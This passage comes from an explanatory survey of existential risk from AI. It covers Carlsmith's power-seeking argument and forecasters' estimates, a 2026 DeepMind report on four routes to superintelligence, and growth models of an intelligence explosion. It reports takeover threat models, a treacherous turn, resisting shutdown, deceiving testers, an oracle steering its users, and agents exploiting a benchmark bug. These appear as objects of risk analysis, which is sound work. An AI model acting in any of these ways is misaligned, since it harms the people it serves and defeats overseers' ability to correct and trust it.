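| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
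| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

People's totals can be a poor guide to how much they agree on the individual steps. Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet the two gave the same figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and trillion-dollar failures. Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to take longer, thought people would find it easier to regain control, and suspected that a misaligned AI's values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than human ones. Wallace's total of 2% is low almost entirely because of timelines. If APS systems are possible, Wallace's other figures imply a 17% chance of disempowerment, about twice what Carlsmith's imply.

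The superforecasters gave the early premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the late ones much lower probabilities. Their medians imply about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage from misaligned AI by 2070, not far from Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagreed much more about whether such damage would lead to humanity's disempowerment, which Carlsmith thought had a 40% chance and the superforecasters 5%.

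Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight their records deserved on questions about the distant future. He also regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill is of limited help. The superforecasters' estimates also depended on the wording of the question. They gave a 6% probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 when asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070.

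### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but they put the overall risk at 1%. Some of the superforecasters' gap may be an artefact, since the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Still, in both cases multiplying the steps gave a lower figure than the direct estimate, as critics of the method expect.

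Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won the nomination.

Nobody disputes the formula. For three steps it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

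which is true by definition. The trouble lies in the numbers people put into it. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the error that Yudkowsky ranks first, which is failing to imagine how much one would have learned by the time a later step came up. Someone judging Trump's chances at the last stage should have pictured a candidate who had already beaten expectations five times. Likewise, someone judging whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar AI failure should picture a world that ignored the warnings before it.

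People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities. If each of six steps should get 95% but a cautious forecaster gives each 85%, the product falls from 74% to 38%. With three steps it would fall only from 86% to 61%, so the error grows with the number of steps. The last complaint is that a catastrophe might not require every step.

Carlsmith discusses all three problems in his report. He replies that a direct guess has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises: APS systems are possible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build (35%), and misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. Carlsmith admits that this is weak reassurance, because he had grown used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

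A long list of necessary steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely, and it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake with a list of alternative routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how small overestimates for each route add up, which can make almost any outcome look likely. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 10%. If a forecaster gives each of them 5% instead, it becomes 40%.

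Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* argues that the intuitive treatment of such chains exaggerates the risk. It replaces each single probability with a range and finds that most of the resulting totals are low, because one low input is enough to produce a low output. Suppose, for example, that two independent steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the risk is below 10% in three cases out of four. But the average is 25%, the same as for two steps of 50%. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the average is the probability that matters. Spreading each input around the same average does not lower that probability if the inputs are independent, and raises it if they tend to be high or low together.

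The steps are still worth keeping because they show that Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner agree about alignment, and that the superforecasters' optimism is about recovery. A forecaster who also makes a direct estimate, as Good Judgment asked its panel to do, can at least see when it differs from the estimate the steps produce.

### Routes outside the six steps

Carlsmith accepts that the product of his six probabilities is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, a system might escape before anyone deployed it, or scientists might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

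Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) suggests there are many more, and lists alternatives at each stage. An AI might become dangerous through an intelligence explosion, through a sudden surplus of computing power, or by mastering a single critical skill such as hacking or biological warfare. It might break out of confinement, or its owners might release it for profit. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, or a smaller one that is still enough to cause a catastrophe. There might be one such AI or many. But not all of these alternatives add to Carlsmith's total. For example, his premises about incentives and deployment already cover an AI that its owners release for profit.

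Soares goes further and reverses the structure. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. On Soares's view, survival has many requirements. Some careful organisation must have enough time to work out how to build an AGI that it can align, then build it and use it to help. Its rivals must be few or cautious, and governments must not get in the way. Eli Lifland, another of the twelve reviewers, made the related complaint that getting to 2070 without a catastrophe is not the same as reaching a state in which one is very unlikely.

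The same beliefs can be expressed as a list of things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or a list of things that must go right to avoid one, because the chance of catastrophe is one minus the chance of avoiding it. Carlsmith's list of things that must go wrong is the natural place to start if powerful AI systems are harmless by default, but the wrong place if they are lethal by default. The arithmetic doesn't show which default is correct.

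Carlsmith's total also leaves out catastrophes in which people never lose control of AI. An entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest tried to include them. It started with Metaculus forecasts, which implied a 17% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. It divided this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get 26%, the chance of such a disaster if AGI arrives by then. It sorted the disasters by how intense the competition was, how fast takeoff was, whether one AI or several dominated, and whether the AI was aligned. For each combination, it estimated how often people would have lost control and how often humanity would fail to recover.

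| If AGI arrives by 2070 | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

On these figures, an assessment that covers only loss of control misses half of the existential risk. Much of that half comes from wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. The figures are fragile, though, because dividing by 65% assumes that every AI disaster by 2100 would happen in a world where AGI had arrived by 2070, and the even split is based on the authors' guesses about each combination. The entry supports the claim that the missing half could be large better than it supports the specific figure of 6%.

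A narrower definition of misalignment can also lower an estimate without making anyone safer. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's forum post about the draft, points out that such a definition moves some dangers from the total to "AI-related" risk in general.

### The case for a much higher figure

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He gives 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophe once misaligned systems are in use, which multiply to about 77%. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the reasoning for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

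The book argues that developers train modern AI systems but do not choose what the systems end up wanting. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sweetness, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence would likewise end up with strange preferences that matched its training only while it was in training. Hardly any such preferences would be best satisfied by a world with people in it, and people would lose a conflict with the superintelligence. They also could not learn from the failure, because they can test alignment methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

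Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is conditional on someone building a superintelligence with anything like current methods. In Carlsmith's terms, they put the probability of each step after timelines and incentives close to 100%.

Carlsmith's report contains the best reply, although it came out four years before the book. Unlike evolution, developers are trying to prevent unwanted goals, and they can search for situations in which a system misbehaves and retrain it. Carlsmith also distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable". People might be able to defeat the first AI systems that make a serious attempt to gain power, especially with help from other AI systems, and a failed attempt would be a very strong warning.

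The reply depends on a period in which AI systems are strong enough to cause alarming harm but too weak to win. Soares expected that period to be short and doubted that people would use it well. Carlsmith concedes part of this, since a more capable system could wait until it was strong enough to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. They therefore disagree largely about the speed of takeoff.

### The case for a much lower figure

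Thorstad's figures for alignment difficulty (0.1%) and disempowerment (0.5%) alone would make his total 32,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. They reflect doubt that AI systems will actually seek power on a scale that disempowers humanity just because power would help with almost any goal.

Some researchers have tried to close this gap with theorems. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* presents five challenges to such theorems and applies them to two models, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that in certain simple environments the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep more options open. But trained systems do not always follow the best strategy, and keeping options open is far less extreme than overthrowing humanity. A count of possible goals, like Gallow's random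 draw of desires, is also a poor guide to the goals that training produces.

Other reviewers had more practical doubts. Ben Garfinkel, whose overall estimate of the risk was 0.4%, thought it might be easy to train systems that do not seek power. Ben Levinstein pointed out that humans are intelligent planners and mostly don't seek much power either.

Carlsmith answers that people avoid seeking power mainly when it is hard to get. Few would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also cites an OpenAI experiment in which teams of AIs played hide and seek in a simulated world. The designers rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet both sides learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The experiment shows that such behaviour can arise without a direct reward.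 It does not show that training would fail to remove the behaviour, because the world was simple and nobody had tried to discourage it. Carlsmith says this part of his argument is among the most likely to mislead.

Showing that a theorem proves too little is a good reason to stop treating power-seeking as established, but it doesn't justify Thorstad's estimate of one in a thousand for alignment difficulty, since the premise could be true without a theorem. A 5% chance that the sceptics were mistaken and Carlsmith's 40% was right would alone bring the figure to 2%, twenty times Thorstad's.

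### Which premises recent evidence bears on

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, but companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and an ordinary chatbot can explain what an AI would gain by preventing its own shutdown. This evidence bears most directly on the premises about timelines and incentives. Carlsmith's 20% chance that planning systems will not be worth building is hard to defend when they are already a major product. Treating both premises as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives a total of about 10%. The early arrival of these systems also weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment, that researchers might have 50 years to work on it.

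Evidence on alignment difficulty is plentiful but harder to interpret. Current models sometimes deceive or resist their testers, but none of the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded gave strong grounds for expecting the same in real use. Good behaviour in tests is ambiguous too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as a set of related claims and adds one he did not list separately, that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from deployment. The better a model can do this, the less its test results reveal about its behaviour in deployment.

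No misaligned AI has caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage. This is weak evidence so far, because AI systems have not controlled enough for long enough to cause that much. The response to smaller incidents is more informative, since Carlsmith's doubts about trillion-dollar failures and about disempowerment both depend on people heeding warnings. The last premise is ethical, so testing models cannot provide evidence for or against it.

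## Google DeepMind's 2026 report on four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Carlsmith focused mostly on what would happen once people had built capable planning systems. In *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and revised since, Genewein and colleagues instead examine how AI could advance from human level to superintelligence and what obstacles it might meet. They assume that developers will solve safety and alignment well enough along the way, and they give no probability of catastrophe. Their analysis is useful to risk assessors because the route AI takes affects what could go wrong and how much warning people would get.

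### A high bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at the ability of the median person. Current models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first AGI would be superhuman in many areas.

The report sets a far higher bar for ASI. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It would do so on virtually any task, and perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and have it solve the problem. A system that matched human experts in every field would not qualify as ASI, but it could still be dangerous, since Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that excel at some tasks that bring power.

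Behind these definitions is a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors, proposed in 2007. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks:

score = sum over all tasks of 2<sup>−K</sup> × V

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves the task's weight. Two agents can have almost the same score and very different abilities. Suppose there were only three tasks, with lengths of one, two and three bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned 90%, 50% and 10% of the possible reward on them would score 0.59, and one that earned 60%, 80% and 90% would score 0.61.

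Universal AI, a theoretical agent also called AIXI, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, starts out favouring the simpler ones, updates them with each observation and picks the actions with the best expected long-run reward. No computer can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly, so the theory defines an upper limit but gives no practical way to measure how close a system is to it. Genewein and colleagues admit that people might not recognise an ASI, because no benchmark yet measures general ability beyond the human level.

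### Tenfold a year

Genewein and colleagues measure the growth of AI's resources in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Each year, they estimate, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in chips grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these changes multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the researchers round down to 10.

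Tenfold annual growth means a factor of 10,000 after four years and 10 billion after ten. If the first AGI is so expensive that only 1,000 copies can run at once, 10,000 could run a year later. After five years, 100 million could run, or one million at a hundred times the speed, even if nobody had built a better model.

Genewein and colleagues warn that each factor is uncertain, that the errors compound, and that nobody knows how long such growth can last. They also say tenfold is near the low end of published estimates, and they cite a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency for recent models, rather than threefold.

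Hardware may be growing more slowly than the report assumes. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. That figure includes both better chips and higher spending, so the comparable figure in the report's estimate is 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75-fold a year. The computing used to train leading language models has grown faster, at about fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI, but it cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips indefinitely.

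| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors as estimated | 11.25× | 32 billion× |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5× | 33 trillion× |
| Computing capacity grows 2.5-fold in total | 7.5× | 560 million× |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5× | 3.4 million× |
| Only algorithms improve | 3× | 59,000× |

Investment is the factor least likely to keep its pace for a decade, because growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years would multiply it about 9,500 times. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that growth rate, it would reach about $380 trillion a year after a decade, roughly three times what the world produces now. A full decade of tenfold growth would therefore need much faster progress in algorithms or chips, or an economy that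 AI had already transformed.

The evidence on efficiency is also hard to interpret. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but both cheaper chips and better algorithms contribute to the decline. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle on other tasks.

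### The four routes

**Scaling** means training larger models on more data and giving them more computing power to work through each problem. Performance has often improved along smooth curves as computing power grew, so this is the only route with a record to extrapolate from. The main uncertainty is how much more capable the extra computing would make the models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing. At that rate, a ten-billionfold increase would still leave just under a third of the error.

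A small fall in error might still bring a large gain in ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so how developers use computing power matters as well as how much they use.

**New paradigms** would replace or greatly change today's method, in which developers train a large neural network to predict data and then refine it. Candidates include systems with a memory they can keep updating, designs that handle very long inputs efficiently, and internal models of the world that let an AI simulate an action's results before taking it. Nobody can predict when such a discovery will come or what resources it will need. A good idea may go unrecognised for years because its advantages appear only at large scale,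 and reaching that scale requires money and equipment that companies have committed to the existing method.

**Collectives** of AI agents could become superintelligent even if no member were. Human organisations already do things no individual could, because their members specialise and work in parallel. A fully automated corporation might do the same, acting as a single "group agent" with its own plans. AI agents might instead trade services in a market, coordinated by prices, and superintelligence could emerge without anyone designing it.

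AI collectives would have some advantages over human ones. An owner can copy a trained agent along with everything it has learned, whereas training another human expert takes years. Copies can share experience directly, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, reducing the need for layers of management. But groups benefit from having different kinds of members, and copies of one model may all think alike. Large groups also spend more effort on coordination. Some problems can't be split up at all, and if a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, adding workers can't make it more than ten times faster.

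Collectives of AGIs could easily pass the threshold for ASI in quantity of work alone. The experts in the definition of ASI put in at least 100,000 years of work between them, while a million AGIs running at a hundred times human speed would do 100 million years' worth in one year. But AGI is defined by the abilities of the median person, and nobody knows for which problems a large amount of ordinary thinking can replace expert insight. Genewein and colleagues think it likely that large enough groups would be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", and call for experiments to measure how group ability changes with size.

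**Recursive improvement** could take three forms, which Genewein and colleagues compare to the ways human abilities grew:

- Better designs correspond to genetic evolution. AI systems write better code for their successors or design better chips.
- Better data corresponds to culture. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, used a neural network to suggest moves and a search to improve on them. The improved moves then became training data for the network.
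- Better division of labour corresponds to cooperation. Specialists do the same work with fewer resources, which frees resources for more specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

The third form is the most doubtful for AI, since today's "specialist" agents are often the same general model with different instructions. The first two are already under way to some extent. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists self-reported estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity, including about fourfold in Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model and about twofold in a study by METR's own staff. Both estimates come with strong caveats. METR also notes that many tests of AI research ability use problems unlike those at leading companies.

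The loop might speed up progress explosively or soon stall, and there is no past case from which to estimate which is more likely. Even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to make chips. The four routes can also reinforce each other. For example, a new algorithm might make agents cheaper to run, letting a company run a larger collective to work on the next algorithm.

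### Seven possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which of their seven bottlenecks would stop progress and which would merely slow it.

The supply of good human-written text may run out later this decade. Models can generate more data by reasoning at length, acting in simulations or playing against each other, all of which scale with computing power. But training on a model's own output can make the next model worse, and it is unclear whether an AGI would still have that problem. The data shortage looks most serious in fields where answers are slow to check or good simulations are unavailable.

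Resources are a second constraint. Growth requires money, energy and chips, and large systems also lose time moving data between chips, so doubling the hardware may not double the useful work. Revenue from AI could pay for more hardware, and more efficient algorithms could reduce how much is needed. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, growth would depend on savings and on what investors and lenders expect AI to earn.

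Neural networks trained mainly by prediction may also reach their limits. They still state falsehoods confidently, follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, and struggle to keep learning after training. So far developers have reduced such problems with additions such as further training, tools and longer reasoning, while keeping the basic method. Genewein and colleagues think this may continue, but they can't rule out a flaw that no addition will fix.

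Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, according to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. They concede that "at the same cost" should exclude growth in investment. Without that growth, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the wait is about 23 months, still short compared with the decades over which chip research got harder. The larger gap in the reply is that extra researchers need extra experiments, which copying an AI does not supply.

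The "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on a vast library of only pre-Newtonian science would arrive at general relativity. If they are right, an ASI would have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, only as fast as experiments can be run. A collective of AI systems might still become superintelligent using existing concepts, through speed and numbers.

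This hypothesis is difficult to test. AI systems have recently settled several open problems in mathematics, and the revised report cites some of the proofs, including one of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. Genewein and colleagues class proving new theorems as mostly exploration within concepts that people supplied. But if every success counts as exploration, the hypothesis predicts very little. Stating in advance which discoveries it rules out would make it more informative.

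Evaluation could fail next, because systems under strong pressure to score well will find the faults in the tests developers use to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheating agents or stop the experiment.

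Possible remedies include contests between AIs, automatically generated tests, and open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Contests give a clear winner but may measure a narrow skill, and scientific progress takes a long time to judge. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) adopts the same four routes and treats their bottlenecks as a problem of grounding. It argues that AI agents need deterministic environments, in which the same action always has the same result. Such environments would make agents easier to check, but companies and markets are rarely so predictable.

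The last bottleneck is deliberate slowdown, whether through regulation, public backlash or a reaction to accidents. Competition makes slowing down harder, because a country or company that holds back may lose ground to one that doesn't. Forecasters of AI progress can treat deliberate slowdown as a source of friction, but for risk assessors it is also a safeguard. Carlsmith's doubts about disempowerment rested partly on it.

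Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI would stall exactly at human level only if several of these bottlenecks were hard limits. With low confidence, they think it more likely that AI either stalls before AGI or passes fairly smoothly into weak superintelligence, unless recursive improvement makes the transition abrupt. They say superintelligence within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed", which is weaker than a forecast, but their evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

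### What each route means for risk

To concentrate on the technology, Genewein and colleagues assume that developers will solve alignment, but they stress that this is "by no means a given". Anyone who uses their report to assess risk has to drop the assumption. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that alignment failures could slow progress along the four routes, since a company can't make good use of a research system it can't control.

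The report's closing sections give several reasons to doubt the assumption. An ASI would have the incentives Bostrom described, to gather resources and resist shutdown. Researchers have designed agents that are indifferent to interruption, but mostly in theory, and nobody has turned those designs into guarantees for the largest models. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so companies have a reason to let AI systems act with less of it. An "oracle" that only answers questions would not be entirely safe either. If its goal were to predict accurately, it could do better by making the world more predictable, for example by steering its users towards easier questions.

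Genewein and colleagues do not compare the four routes by danger or warning time. The comparison below combines their descriptions with inferences they do not make.

Scaling probably offers the most warning of the four routes. Google DeepMind points out that it is the only one with past data behind it. Outsiders could therefore watch for large new data centres, and developers could test each model before training a larger one. However, smooth curves forecast average performance and may not help much in predicting when a model will acquire a specific dangerous ability, such as hiding its aims from testers. The characteristic failure on this route is the classic one of a single very capable model turning out to be misaligned.

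A new paradigm would make both forecasts and safeguards less reliable. Genewein and colleagues call predictions beyond such a shift "quite vacuous". Safety techniques designed for language models might also fail on a different kind of system, and laws triggered by the amount of computing used in training could miss a method that needs far less, though they don't mention either problem. A new method might take time to prove itself at scale, which would give some warning, but that time could be much shorter if companies could run the method in their existing data centres.

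The most important change in a collective of AI agents might happen after testing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work. The collective could therefore become far more capable without a new model being released, and tests of a single agent would not show it. Copies would also share any flaw in the original, so they could fail at the same time, as Dung and Mai feared safeguards might.

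How easily people could intervene would depend on the form of the collective. A company that runs a million copies can count them and switch them off, but no single operator could do that to a market of agents with thousands of owners. Businesses might also come to depend on such a market long before anyone judged it superintelligent. That resembles a gradual loss of influence more than a takeover. Genewein and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they ask how people could steer groups that produce more than humans can read.

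Recursive improvement could leave the least time to respond, as Genewein and colleagues imply when they say the transition might be rapid. How much warning there was would depend on what was improving. Outsiders can see new chips being made, since that takes factories and months of production, but better code and training data could spread through one company's systems without any public sign. If AI systems also wrote the tests and prepared the data for their successors, a flaw in one generation could weaken the checks on the next. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI contributes to AI research, but note that outsiders can estimate some of the key quantities only indirectly.

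## Growth models of an intelligence explosion

Genewein and colleagues left open whether recursive improvement would speed up AI research explosively or soon stall. Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out the conditions for each outcome with growth models, equations that relate how fast AI improves to how capable it already is. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses such models.

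### Three values of one exponent

The usual starting point is

rate of improvement = k × A<sup>r</sup>

Here A measures AI capability and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly capability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate.

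If k and the starting value of A are both 1, then A at time t is (1 + t/5)<sup>5</sup> for r = 0.8, e<sup>t</sup> for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/5)<sup>5</sup> for r = 1.2.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

With r = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five units of time and A passes every finite value. Mathematicians call this a singularity. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

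At time 1 the values in the three columns are still close. Today's capability tests are too noisy to distinguish 2.5 from 3.1, so researchers could struggle to recognise an explosion in its early stages.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something would stop the growth first, as a colony of bacteria stops growing when its food runs out. But the equation could still describe the growth well while AI improved by many orders of magnitude.

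### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The value of r depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress in general:

rate of improvement = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

In this version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as a field advances. As a result, technology would grow more slowly than exponentially with a fixed number of researchers.

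AI could change this by making the number of researchers depend on the technology. Suppose AI can do research as well as people, and let A be the efficiency with which it uses computing power. A company with a stock of computing power C can then run a number of artificial researchers proportional to C × A, so doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives

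rate of improvement = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If C is constant, this becomes the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and 0.8 if those values are swapped.

Ord traces this step to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. Better software, for example, helps engineers design chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so a loop that is too weak to do this alone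 can still contribute.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes this automation, so it does not forecast when a singularity might happen.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how likely each loop is to keep AI progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production has the highest estimate but would probably be the slowest to start, because it depends most on building factories. These figures are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. They concern only whether progress would speed up, so the acceleration could still be small or brief.

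Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They ran a model many times with randomly drawn inputs, including how far software could improve before reaching its limits. One of them later conceded that the uncertainty about those limits was far wider than the model allowed, and that very dramatic explosions should therefore be given more probability. A wider range would presumably also include more cases where software reached its limits early.

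### The time each cycle takes

The first equation has no middle ground between exponential growth and a singularity, because r is either above 1 or not. Ord shows that other equations do. One example is

rate of improvement = A × log(A)

If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. It eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at all times. AI research might follow this equation if A were the number of artificial researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they learned from each other's work. Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, though, and growth could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicated effort or new ideas became harder to find.

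Ord's second correction makes this middle ground much wider. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but developers work in cycles, using each system to help build the next. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. If there is a minimum generation time, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds only a finite amount, so growth can be extremely fast without reaching a singularity. For example, if A starts at 2 and each three-month cycle squares it, A reaches 65,536 after one year and about 10<sup>77</sup> after two.

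A singularity requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the length of each cycle must shrink towards zero fast enough to fit them all in. Solomonoff imagined AIs that did research to make computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would double their own speed, so if the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months. They would pass every finite speed within four years. Cycles of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. If the cycles do shrink fast enough, adding only 1 to A in each is sufficient.

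Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But the gains will probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

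Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases. Human researchers set the initial exponential pace. As AI takes over more of their work, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. On this view, there could be a period of faster-than-exponential growth, but it would not literally reach the six-year singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation.

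*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model, which also supports the emphasis on cycle time. The model divides the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is below 1, the effects of an improvement weaken from one cycle to the next. If research moves fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits growth. The model also shows that when companies share improvements, the industry can become self-amplifying even if no single company is. A regulator who examined each company separately could miss this.

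Rising growth rates are therefore not proof of an approaching singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the capability would increase roughly 310-fold in a year but would never become infinite. Measuring returns over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion either, since later returns may differ. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much shorter the cycles were getting.

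### More researchers or better ones

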